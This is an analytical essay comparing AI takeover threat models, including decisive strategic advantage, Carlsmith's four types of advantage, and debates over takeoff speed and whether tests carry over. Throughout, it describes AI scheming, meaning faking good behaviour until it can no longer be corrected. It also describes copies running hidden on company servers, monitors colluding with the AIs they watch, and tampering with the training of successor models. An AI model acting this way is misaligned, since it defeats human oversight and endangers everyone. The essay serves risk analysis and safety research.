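# Partial, contested and decisive AI takeover scenarios compared

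## What an AI takeover threat model specifies

An AI takeover is an event or process in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against the will of humans, with or without killing people. The worry is nearly as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Specialists still disagree about how seriously to take it. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton regard the threat as real, while Yann LeCun has called it ridiculous. People who take it seriously disagree about what an attempt would look like. Some expect a single decisive move by an AI already strong enough to win. Others expect a range of attempts, including some that fail, partly succeed, meet organised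 resistance or end in a bargain.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales reserves the word "takeover" for cases in which AI systems actively seize power. This definition excludes a dictator who uses obedient AI to rule everybody else. It also excludes the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), in which AI gradually replaces human labour and thinking until voting and consumer choice no longer have much influence.

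Takeover in this active sense usually presupposes a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with what its developers or users intend. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others rather than specifying its aims directly, and they cannot fully predict the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither system threatened anyone, and most misalignment is similarly harmless. It becomes a takeover concern only when the AI is also capable and power would help it achieve its aims.

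Scheming means behaving well in training or testing in order to gain power later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that because developers correct the bad behaviour they can see, a misaligned AI that understands this does better by faking good behaviour until they can no longer correct it. By the time anyone noticed, it might have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down.

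Loss of control is the broadest of these terms. It covers any situation in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, though definitions differ on whether this must be permanent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that people who use the phrase typically have in mind takeover by capable, misaligned AIs, and often never define control. But an AI that is merely unpredictable and pursues no goal can be out of control without seeking power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) acknowledges this case but sets it aside.

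### The elements of a threat model

A threat model specifies who or what could cause a harm, with what abilities and motives, by what route, and against what defences. The practice is established in computer security. The US standards agency NIST defines *threat modeling* in its glossary as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and defence sides of a system. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the techniques for assessing risks that have not yet occurred.

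In an AI takeover the attacker is an AI system, and security researchers have only recently begun to include such attackers in their threat models. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists misaligned AI agents as a threat actor alongside terrorist organisations. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) profile an uncontrolled AI using the Diamond Model, a cyber defence framework that describes an adversary through its capabilities, infrastructure and victims. They believe they are the first to formally apply such a framework to a non-human actor.

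A takeover threat model should specify which AI systems act, how strong they are relative to everyone else, what their goals are, who resists, and what counts as the end state. Many accounts specify only two or three of these.

A threat model specifies **which systems act**. The actor might be one model, thousands of copies of one model, or different systems from rival companies that find a way to cooperate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* allows for anything from a single AI to many. A threat model in which many AIs act together should explain why they would. Bales notes that this depends on whether humans have anything to offer the AIs as allies, and on whether AIs can make deals with one another more easily than with people.

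A threat model specifies how strong the AI is relative to its opponents. A hacking ability that would have overwhelmed the defenders of 2020 may achieve little against defenders who have AI of their own. Strength also depends as much on where the AI is deployed as on its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three relevant features of the deployment: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach from there, and what it has permission to do. An AI with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both. The greatest level of strength is a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough for complete world domination.

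A takeover threat model specifies what the AIs want. An AI wants something, in this sense, if it selects actions because they promote that thing. The usual argument for expecting AIs to seek power is that power, more or less by definition, helps with a wide variety of goals, so AIs with very different goals would all have a reason to collect it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats this argument as credible but not established, and considers the objection that even systems that optimise outcomes may have no motive to accumulate extreme amounts of power. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. An AI is much harder to bargain with if nobody understands its goal. If it wants something humans can recognise, such as higher production, they can threaten that thing or trade over it.

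Of the elements in a threat model, authors most often leave out who resists the takeover. Candidates include the developer's security staff, cloud providers, police, armies, the general public and other AIs. Bales raises the possibility that AI systems that respect human flourishing would build safeguards against those that do not.

**End state.** Bales separates three kinds of human disempowerment. In domination, AIs hold illegitimate power over what people do. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build a decent life, including access to food, shelter and social ties. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes, which could happen even while people live in comfort. Bales concludes that the most radical forms require AIs to have extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. Anyone who names extinction or total disenfranchisement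 as the end state is therefore also making a claim about how powerful AIs will be, and has to defend it.

### Seven scenarios and their settings

These settings vary widely across seven takeover stories from the earlier literature. The oldest story, often called "brain in a box", is the one most readers remember from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A single AI quickly goes from modest to superhuman ability at every task, in a world otherwise much like today's. Its goal is either a badly chosen training objective or something arbitrary that arose during training. Once it has improved itself far enough, nobody can stop it.

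In Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like, part 2", companies and governments gradually hand important work to many AIs, which have picked up goals unrelated to their training, such as not getting shut down. At first, the AIs obey because obedience serves those goals best. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, and their failure sets off others. After the crisis, the surviving AIs are too capable and too entrenched for humans to remove.

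The other five come from Christiano, Andrew Critch and Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Scenario | Pace of AI progress | Which AIs take over | What they want | When humans can no longer reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One | A badly chosen objective, or an arbitrary goal | After rapid self-improvement |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Sudden jump, over several months | Several, which divide the world among themselves | Maximum production and exchange, each in its own industry | By about the second year, when people depend on the AIs and cannot breach their defences |
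| What failure looks like, part 1 (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Measurable stand-ins, such as fewer reported crimes | No single moment |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | A world that looks good to human judges | When the AIs can control what humans' sensors show |
| Production Web (Critch) | Gradual | Many | Maximum output | When the AIs can use up what humans need and nobody can stop them |
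| What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) | Gradual | Many | Goals unrelated to training, such as avoiding shutdown | During a war, disaster or cyberattack |
| Soft takeoff (Kokotajlo) | Fast, but with no sudden jump | One that pulls ahead of the others | Misaligned goals of either kind | When that AI can defeat all opposition |

None of these scenarios is the consensus view. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among possible causes. On average, they gave 16 per cent to a superintelligence scenario like "brain in a box", 18 per cent to part 1 of "What failure looks like", 16 per cent to part 2, 26 per cent to war and misuse combined, and a quarter to "other".

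The seven stories differ in the AIs' pace, number and motives, but all of them end with the AIs winning everything. Smaller failures do happen along the way. In Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story", a factory AI colludes with the AI auditors to produce a glowing quarterly report, and humans patch the problem. But no story ends with humans defeating a serious attempt, or with an AI that holds one country and gets no further. When the stories show resistance, it is mostly already futile.

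### A threshold or a range

The dispute is over whether that shared ending reflects something real about takeover or only a habit of the people who write about it. To state the two positions precisely, let *s* be the strength of the AIs relative to everyone else, *a*(*s*) the probability that AIs of that strength make a serious attempt to take power, and *w*(*s*) the probability that such an attempt succeeds completely. On the threshold view, *a* is close to zero below some level of strength and *w* is close to one above it, so failed serious attempts should be very rare. On the graded view, *a* is well above zero while *w* is well short of one across a band of strengths wide enough to matter. Some attempts in that band would fail, some would take control of a company or a region but get no further, and some would turn into a long fight.

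The threshold view can rest on either of two claims. The first is that an AI would wait until it could win. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) sets out the reasoning that an AI with a hidden objective has an incentive to conceal it until humans can no longer interfere. This would keep *a* near zero for as long as the AI could still lose. The second is that AI strength grows so fast that the world passes through the dangerous band in weeks, leaving little time for a half-strong AI to try anything, patient or not.

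Critics have mostly challenged the claim about patience. *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that an AI that waits may never get its chance, because further training could change its goal or the developer could replace it with a newer model. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace questions whether taking over the world is the natural aim. There are many ways to spread one's values a little, and Grace expects powerful attempts to do so from AIs that could not yet take over.

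Bollinger and colleagues see the literature shifting towards a graded view of loss of control. They write that older work treated it as an event that either happens or does not, whereas they call it "a matter of degree". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise expects it to emerge gradually. This supports a graded view of takeover less than it seems to, because loss of control is a broader concept. Bollinger and colleagues count a chatbot that slips past one of its guardrails as a mild case, though it has made no bid for power. Loss of control could therefore vary by degree even if all takeover attempts were decisive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues against an "all or nothing" view, but there the view is that everything depends on solving alignment, and the paper says little about takeovers that partly succeed.

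People on both sides tend to conflate how likely intermediate events are with whether to plan for them. The second question is about where effort does the most good. Someone could expect several failed attempts and still prepare only for the decisive case, reasoning that society would recover from the failures but not from extinction, or that defences able to hold a very strong AI would also hold a weaker one. Someone else could think failed attempts improbable and still want plans for them, reasoning that those are the cases in which a good response changes the result. Evidence that fairly weak AI agents take access without permission bears directly on likelihood, but using it to guide planning also requires a judgement about how much each kind of defence would help.

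### One company's computers

Suppose a company runs a few hundred copies of one AI model as software engineers. A group of these copies obtains passwords without permission and starts running on the company's servers without appearing in the logs that staff read, doing work no one assigned.

The actors are copies of a single model, which probably share whatever aims they have. Their power is mostly confined to the company. Their aims are unknown, but they might want to finish a task without interruption or avoid replacement by the next model. The security team would resist if it knew, and so might the cloud provider, the police and any other AI the company uses as a monitor. The end state so far is hidden access to some machines, far short of any of Bales's three kinds of disempowerment.

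Bollinger and colleagues use two threat models, and this case falls between them. In one, a power-seeking agent escapes from its original environment and acquires its own resources. In the other, an institution legitimately deploys an agent that overreaches, going beyond what anyone intended. They judge that AI already has the abilities this second model requires. The agents in the example have not escaped, but they have done more than overreach, because they hold access that nobody granted and are hiding it.

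On the threshold view, the question is whether these agents could take over the world. If they could, the servers are only the first step and the outcome is close to settled. If they could not, the company has a security breach, possibly an expensive one, and has learned little about takeover, since an AI able to win would not have shown itself this way. On the graded view, the interesting cases lie between these two. The agents might copy themselves to rented machines abroad before anyone notices, lock the company out of its own data and offer terms, or lose everything when an engineer cuts the power. The kind of company matters too. At a retailer, the damage might stop at the retailer. At an AI developer, the same agents could tamper with the training of the next model, and whatever they put there would reach every customer who uses it. *AI Integrity* describes this route.

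## Decisive strategic advantage

Scenarios in which a single AI takes over the world assume that it has become strong enough to do so. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls this position a decisive strategic advantage. An AI project holds this advantage when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project could hold it without using it to take over.

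Bostrom also asked whether the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton's main powers are preventing any internal or external threat to its supremacy and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that spread everywhere and that people enforced on one another.

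A singleton and a decisive strategic advantage can each exist without the other. States could create a singleton by treaty even if none of them could have conquered the others, and an AI with a decisive advantage could leave the world as it is because it has no use for ruling it. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human organisation to turn its advantage into a singleton, and that a singleton might last forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop every internal challenge. The permanence that people often read into the word "decisive" comes from these further claims, not from the definition.

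### An advantage over whom

The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough to dominate today's. For the same reason, imagining a superintelligence let loose in the present world is misleading. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects that by the time the first superintelligence arrives, somewhat weaker AIs will already have changed the world, partly by improving the security around that superintelligence.

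The lead over rivals therefore matters more than the level of ability, and a modest lead can grow. Bostrom imagines an AI that needs a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence. After nine months it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and it reaches strong superintelligence three months later. A rival project six months behind would not reach the nine-month point until month 15, three months after the leader has finished. In the six twentieth-century technology races that Bostrom examined, including those for the fission bomb and human spaceflight, the runner-up trailed by one to 60 months, so a six-month lead would not be unusual.

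Paul Christiano was more sceptical in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Small groups with a new technology usually sell it or lose their lead, because the rest of the world is so much larger. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which is conceivable but unlikely. When a reader objected that matching the world's armies might be enough, Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than those armies. But the estimate depends heavily on the starting size. By the same arithmetic, a project with a trillion-dollar budget would need only a tenfold jump.

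### Four hard cases

The usual historical test case is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, guesses about how soon other countries would get the bomb were a crucial influence on policy. Bostrom writes that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or have been in a position to achieve one. The second description fits better, because in the spring of 1947 the American stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled, and the air force had no clear doctrine for using them. The Soviet Union had also just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, as a reader of Grace's guide pointed out, so losing a few cities might not have broken it.

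The United States had a few years in which it might have built an arsenal large enough to dictate terms. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike. In 1946 the government instead proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it because other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

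Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes including willingness in the definition, because actors sometimes pass up chances to seize control. Under that definition, a plague that spares only a chosen few might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group, but not to a democracy that would never release it. This makes sense for comparing weapons. Bostrom's definition, which leaves out willingness, is more useful for studying AI takeover, because people disagree about whether a strong AI would try to take over, and the definition shouldn't settle that question.

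An AI might be able to kill everyone with a pathogen but stop running soon afterwards, because it depends on power stations that humans operate. It would fall outside Bostrom's definition because it could not rule the world. This gap led the researcher Kaj Sotala to look for a weaker standard. Carlsmith's looser wording, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans, would include such an AI.

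*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), by contrast, requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. This seems too strict. Pimpale gives the example of a drone swarm that an AI company builds in secret. The company might be unable to counter an early police raid but could still win if nobody suspected anything. Whether an advantage is decisive can therefore depend on what rivals know as well as what they have.

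It is harder to say whether an agent has a decisive strategic advantage if it could win only with allies. Readers of Grace's guide argued over Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. One objected that local rebels had joined them in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. I think the answer depends on how far the agent can count on its allies.

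An AI that can reliably bribe, persuade or deceive other actors can in effect use their strength as its own. If those actors can refuse, or insist on a real share of the winnings, the AI is only one member of a possible coalition.

An agent may also have the advantage without knowing it, as a chess player can have a forced win and fail to see it. Carlsmith observes that an AI's search for plans may miss options that it would have liked. Such an AI still meets Bostrom's definition, which doesn't depend on what the agent believes. An AI that would quickly find a winning plan if it tried is as dangerous as one that already has a plan, but if it would miss the plan and fail, its advantage has no practical effect. An AI could also overrate its position, attempt a takeover and lose, so failed attempts could happen even if every AI waited until it felt certain.

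### Carlsmith's four types

Bostrom's definition also doesn't specify how many AIs hold the advantage. Grace notes that the copies of an AI could together outperform all of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because different people control them and they follow no common plan. In 2024 Carlsmith divided the concept into four types while trying to work out when humans would face a "first critical try", the first time an AI could take over if it chose to, so that humans depend on its motives.

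A single AI has a **unilateral** advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI. "Brain in a box" is the standard example. Disaster then requires only that this one AI try to take over. Carlsmith wants people to keep the rest of the world strong enough relative to each AI that none reaches this position. That means spreading AI-driven power among many holders and improving defences as AIs improve. This becomes much harder if one project starts far ahead, or if an AI can copy and improve itself very quickly.

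Which scenarios belong to this type depends on what counts as one AI. In 2024 Carlsmith treated copies of a model as a single agent if they shared a lineage and worked towards the same outcomes in the world. Carlsmith's later essay suggests counting each copy separately. If ten thousand copies of one model could seize power together, they would have a unilateral advantage under the 2024 definition but not under the later one. The danger is the same either way. However, the copies may not share goals, since each might want power for itself.

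A group of AIs has a **coordination** advantage if its members could take over by working together, and are able to work together if they try. For example, one AI might guard a country's computer networks while another flies its military drones and a third checks both for misconduct. None of them could seize power alone, but they might manage it together if the third approved actions it should report. A takeover would require every AI the plan needs to choose to join, and they would have to coordinate successfully. Carlsmith thinks anyone who predicts such a plot should explain why the AIs would find it worthwhile, given that sharing power leaves less for each, and why they would not prefer a deal that included some humans. People could prevent this kind of advantage by relying less on AI agents for defence, or by denying AIs the private channels they would need to coordinate. Carlsmith expects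 the second approach to be difficult with highly superintelligent AIs.

A **short-term correlation** advantage exists when humans would lose power if some set of AIs all sought it within a short period, without cooperating. Suppose one company's best model breaks free, people call in another company's model to help stop it, and that model then breaks free as well. Such attempts would rarely coincide by pure chance, but AIs can react to the same event. A war might make seizing power more promising to many of them at once, and one AI's attempt might prompt others to move before humans tighten security.

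A shared cause can make it far more likely that many AIs go rogue at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that disaster requires ten AIs to go rogue in the same month, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten do is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But if there is a 1 per cent chance of war in any month, and war raises each AI's chance to 90 per cent, the probability becomes roughly 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35 per cent a month, almost all of it due to war. Blocking communication between the AIs would not lower this figure, which is why Carlsmith considers the short-term type harder to avoid than the coordination type. Using AIs with different training might help, but Carlsmith warns that similar training methods could make even rival companies' AIs behave alike.

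AIs with a **long-term correlation** advantage would take power from humans even if their separate attempts were spread over a long period. For example, one AI might escape from its developer and copy itself across server farms in one country. Six months later, an unrelated AI does the same elsewhere. More follow, and humans never fully deal with one before the next appears. Disaster requires repeated escapes and repeated failures to contain them. This type would be more worrying than the short-term one if it existed, because the attempts need not be close together. But it is easier to avoid, because people have more time to notice each escape and recover full control before the next.

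### Relying on other AIs

Keeping any single AI from a unilateral advantage might not make humans safe, because the obvious way to do it is to use other AIs as guards. Carlsmith considers an argument that this only replaces one kind of advantage with another:

1. At some point, developers will build an AI so powerful that only other powerful AI agents can keep it from having a unilateral advantage.
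2. Together, that AI and its guards would be strong enough to take over.
3. They would be able to coordinate if they tried.
4. They would therefore have a coordination advantage.

Carlsmith finds the opening premise likely but not certain. Humans and AI tools that are not agents could do some of the guarding. People can check the workings of some technologies, and in some areas defence may be easier than attack. Weaker AIs could also do much of the work in advance. Once an AI has repaired the security holes in a hospital's network, the repairs keep working whatever that AI later decides to do, unless it left a hole on purpose.

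The premise about combined strength holds if the guards are all that keeps the powerful AI from a unilateral advantage. The AI then gains that advantage as soon as they stand aside, and they need not fight on its behalf. The premise would be doubtful if the guards could call on outside help, because restraining someone takes less power than conquering the world. A night watchman can stop a burglar by calling the police, but the two of them together could not take over the city. The opening premise rules out such help. How many guards must stand aside depends on the design. With five guards, all five would have to defect if any one of them could stop the AI alone, but one defection is enough if the defence works only when all five do their jobs.

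Humans may have the most influence over whether the AIs can coordinate. AIs that monitor other AIs might have no unobserved way to make a deal. But Carlsmith points out that AIs could coordinate without communicating if each correctly anticipated what the others would do. A monitoring AI might recognise that another AI was seeking power and let it continue because it expected to benefit.

Even if every premise is true, humans are better off depending on several AIs than on one, provided the AIs differ enough that one bad system cannot take over alone. If the AIs guarding a system are copies of it, the improvement could be very small.

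### Several thresholds

Carlsmith's types of advantage do not fit on the single scale of strength that the threshold view relies on. A unilateral advantage depends on how strong one AI is compared with everyone else, including other AIs. A coordination advantage depends on a group's combined strength and on whether its members can work together. The correlation types also depend on how quickly humans can repair the damage. A world could therefore be exposed to a coordinated takeover for years even though no single AI could win.

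Each threshold is also blurred, because any attempt has only some probability of success. Carlsmith acknowledges that there might be no single moment when an AI gains a decisive advantage, only a series of AIs that are each more likely to succeed than the last. Carlsmith's later essay distinguishes "easy" power-seeking, which is very likely to succeed, from attempts with a real but lower chance. An AI with a 30 per cent chance of success has to weigh the consequences of failure, which an AI that is almost sure to win can largely ignore.

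The correlation types are decisive in that humans lose power, but "strategic advantage" describes them poorly. Carlsmith admits that these types stretch the concept, since AIs acting separately may have no common strategy and might even fight one another, with no singleton emerging and no one achieving world domination. Carlsmith's later term, "global vulnerability condition", is a better name. It covers any situation where humans keep their power only through some combination of restrictions on AIs and the AIs' choice not to seek power. A single AI with a decisive advantage is the extreme case. Long-term correlation is closer to the graded view of takeover, because each escape is a partial success that humans might still reverse.

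### How states use the idea

States can also use AI to seek a decisive advantage over one another. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build superintelligence could easily neutralise its rivals' defences and then stay ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls a similar position a "strategic monopoly" and warns that fear of one could lead other states to take preventive action. A state that seemed close to a decisive advantage might therefore be attacked before gaining it.

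The doctrine assumes that the winning state can control its AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this assumption as a possibly fundamental flaw, because advanced AI systems will probably have their own goals. If the state loses control, the AI may hold the decisive advantage instead.

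## The case that a sufficiently capable AI would succeed

Defining a decisive strategic advantage does not show that any AI will ever have one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that some AI will, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their chapter on a conflict with a superintelligence has the title "We'd Lose", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* calls it "a dicey affair" to try to counter or contain such an AI. With some additions from other writers, the argument runs as follows:

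1. An AI much more capable than its opponents would have many routes to victory, and defenders would have to block all of them.
2. AI capability will grow so fast that the world spends little time in the range where the result of an attempt is uncertain.
3. Tests on AIs too weak to win do not reliably show what AIs strong enough to win will do.
4. Humanity therefore faces a first critical try, with its future depending on an AI's motives.

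The first critical try comes as soon as some AI could win, however slowly the world reached that point. The argument uses the claim about tests to show why that try is dangerous, and the claim about speed to show how much practice people get beforehand. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven, partly because the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

### Many routes to victory

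Joe Carlsmith words the first premise most strongly, as the claim that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high probability of success, by a very wide variety of methods. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* makes a similar claim about AIs that turned against humanity together. The methods people usually imagine include hacking, bribery, persuasion and engineered disease. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable infects the world with a virus that causes twelve kinds of cancer.

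The variety of methods matters because defenders would have to block all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has 50 independent routes to power and defenders have a 95 per cent chance of closing each one. The chance that they close all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. With only ten routes, it would be about 60 per cent.

But an open route helps the AI only if the AI can find it. If it picked one of the 50 at random, it would succeed 5 per cent of the time, and a failed attempt would probably alert the defenders. The AI also has to complete every step of the route it chooses. If a route has five steps, an 80 per cent chance of success at each step gives a 33 per cent chance overall, while a 99 per cent chance at each gives 95 per cent. So the premise depends less on the number of routes than on how well the AI can tell which ones are open and how reliably it can carry out a long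 plan.

How capable the AI must be depends on how much new research a takeover requires and how vulnerable people are. If society has one crucial weakness, such as no defence against a new virus, a fairly modest AI that can exploit it might be enough. Without such a weakness, the AI would need to do an extraordinary amount of research, and some methods may have hard limits. Nobody knows, for example, whether an AI could be much more persuasive than the most persuasive humans. Carlsmith adds that if an AI can win in only a few ways, such as hacking data centres or lying to people, developers have a better chance of blocking them or training the AI to avoid them.

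The defenders will also have AI. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objects in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares leave this out, or treat the defenders' AIs as too weak to matter. He expects that as AIs improve, a society that uses them will get better at defending itself and at research on controlling AI.

Critics of this objection doubt that people could rely on the AIs that build the defences. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* records a dispute over a proposed wearable device that would detect an infection and inject a treatment. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such defences would be plausible if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones. Another commenter noted that misaligned AIs could fail to produce whichever defence would stop them, or produce a poor version.

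Better defences make takeover harder, but how much harder depends on whether people can trust the AIs that build them or check the results themselves. The premise that a sufficiently capable AI would succeed is close to true by definition. It is much less clear that anyone will build an AI far enough ahead to take over a world that has been using AI to prepare.

### How long the uncertain range might last

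The uncertain range here means the levels of capability at which an AI's takeover attempt would have between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of success. The time the world spends in this range depends on how wide it is and how fast capability grows. Most of the debate is about speed, but nobody has measured the width, and even fast progress could take years to cross a wide range.

One widely used measure of the speed of AI progress is how long a person would take to do the tasks that AI can complete. Citing measurements by the research organisation METR, Barak put the growth in 2025 at roughly fourfold a year. Barak expected AIs to move from coding tasks of minutes or hours to tasks of days and then months. By December 2026 the strongest public models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which fits that forecast so far. At fourfold growth, moving from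 tasks of one working day to one working year, about 250 times longer, would take another four years.

Barak infers that real gaps will separate an AI that matches a top human hacker, one that matches a top hacking team and one that matches the best state hackers. This is weak evidence against the second premise, because task length is only a proxy for the ability to take over. An AI might manage year-long software projects and still be unable to run a power station, or it might need only a week of work to find the one weakness it needed.

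AI capability could also grow faster once AIs do most AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes an older forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson. In it, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Capability rises gradually in this forecast, but the world still has only about four years to adapt to more change than most centuries bring.

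Barak works through a more extreme case, in which each model trains a smarter successor in half the time. If the first model takes eight months, the second takes four, the third takes two, and so on. The endless series would finish within 16 months, and every model after the first would arrive in the last eight. Barak doubts this will happen, because smarter models have so far needed more computing power, and new chips and data centres take time to build. Barak expects AI's help with research mainly to sustain the existing growth.

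Kokotajlo, replying to Barak, agreed that progress would be fairly continuous but thought it would still be too fast to allow much practice at controlling AIs. Kokotajlo did not expect any AI to scheme against its developer, take over the developer's data centre and cause more trouble before somebody caught it and shut it down. If such incidents happened repeatedly before an AI could win, Kokotajlo would expect several chances to learn how to control AIs of that strength.

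Developers also release models one at a time, so capability could jump from below the uncertain range to above it in a single release, even if the long-run trend is smooth. Barak considers large jumps unlikely as long as several companies release models often, because each model is then only slightly better than the last.

Some people's estimates of the chance of takeover depend heavily on how long AIs stay near human level before becoming clearly superintelligent. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay setting out the pessimistic case, judged takeover about a third as likely if people had three years to work with near-human AIs before that point. Clara Collier, a critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writes in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's story makes sense only with "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and earlier systems.

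Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can face a first critical try without a sudden jump in AI capability. On their view, even gradual progress eventually moves from failures that people can learn from to failures that kill everyone, and methods developed before that point still have to work after it. They are right that no sudden jump is required. But their confidence that people will fail the first critical try is harder to justify if people have years of experience with AIs that are nearly strong enough to kill everyone.

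### Pulling ahead in a gradual takeoff

One AI might pull far ahead even if the world as a whole progresses gradually. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. During the industrial era, a 30-year lead in technology was often overwhelming. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 could probably have conquered the world of 1910. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years, and technology companies sometimes get that far ahead.

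A leading company could stay ahead without discovering more than everyone else combined, because it could use all the public discoveries while keeping its own secret. Spies and leaks would narrow the lead, but Kokotajlo saw no reason for them to become 10 or 100 times faster as well. He put the chance that a gradual takeoff would give one project or AI a decisive strategic advantage at more than 30 per cent.

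Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had found a serious mistake in this argument, which was to confuse a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose the runner-up makes ten discoveries a year and needs 30 to reach the leader's present position, so the leader is three years ahead. If public progress then makes everyone ten times faster, the runner-up makes 100 discoveries a year and needs less than four months to make those 30. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret discoveries instead of 30.

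In this example, faster progress shortens the lead required for victory from 30 years to three. It also shortens the actual lead in the same proportion, from three years to under four months, so the leader is no closer to winning than before.

Kokotajlo compares the two projects to cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other and they accelerate identically, the distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind pushes both cars equally and provides most of the acceleration, the time gap shrinks.

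Under the corrected argument, one project could still gain a decisive advantage if research is concentrated enough. Kokotajlo thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do about 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. But if many companies contribute and publish, gradual progress makes a decisive advantage less likely, which is close to the opposite of what Kokotajlo first concluded.

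### Whether tests carry over

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods, Before and After. In the Before period, AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals. In the After period, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Developers can run tests only in the Before period, but the results have to hold in the After period.

A supplement to the book, which Barak's critics cite, compares this to choosing a national dictator. You could first make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town and watch for abuses of power. But Bob would know that the townspeople could still remove him, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge how his daughters would treat him once they held his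 power.

Developers could try to stage a convincing opportunity for takeover and see whether the AI took it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the developers would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know what would convince it. That theory would not have been tested in a real opportunity for takeover, and a more capable successor might think differently.

But a change in conditions does not always matter. The researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Anyone arguing that tests will fail has to identify a difference that affects the behaviour being tested. The supplement identifies one, which is that an AI that could win has a reason to act on hidden aims that a weaker AI mostly lacks. This is a reason to distrust a misaligned AI's good behaviour in tests. It is a much weaker reason to distrust tests of an AI whose aims really are good,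 but the developers do not know in advance which kind they have.

Barak thinks the story of Bob leaves out the intermediate stages. In practice there would be many Bobs, and people would gradually give them real responsibilities, first over small tasks, then over a town, a province and a country. To reach that last stage without warning, all of them would have to hide their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Having many copies also makes perfect concealment less likely. If each of 100,000 copies had a one in 10,000 chance of giving itself away, about ten would be expected to do so.
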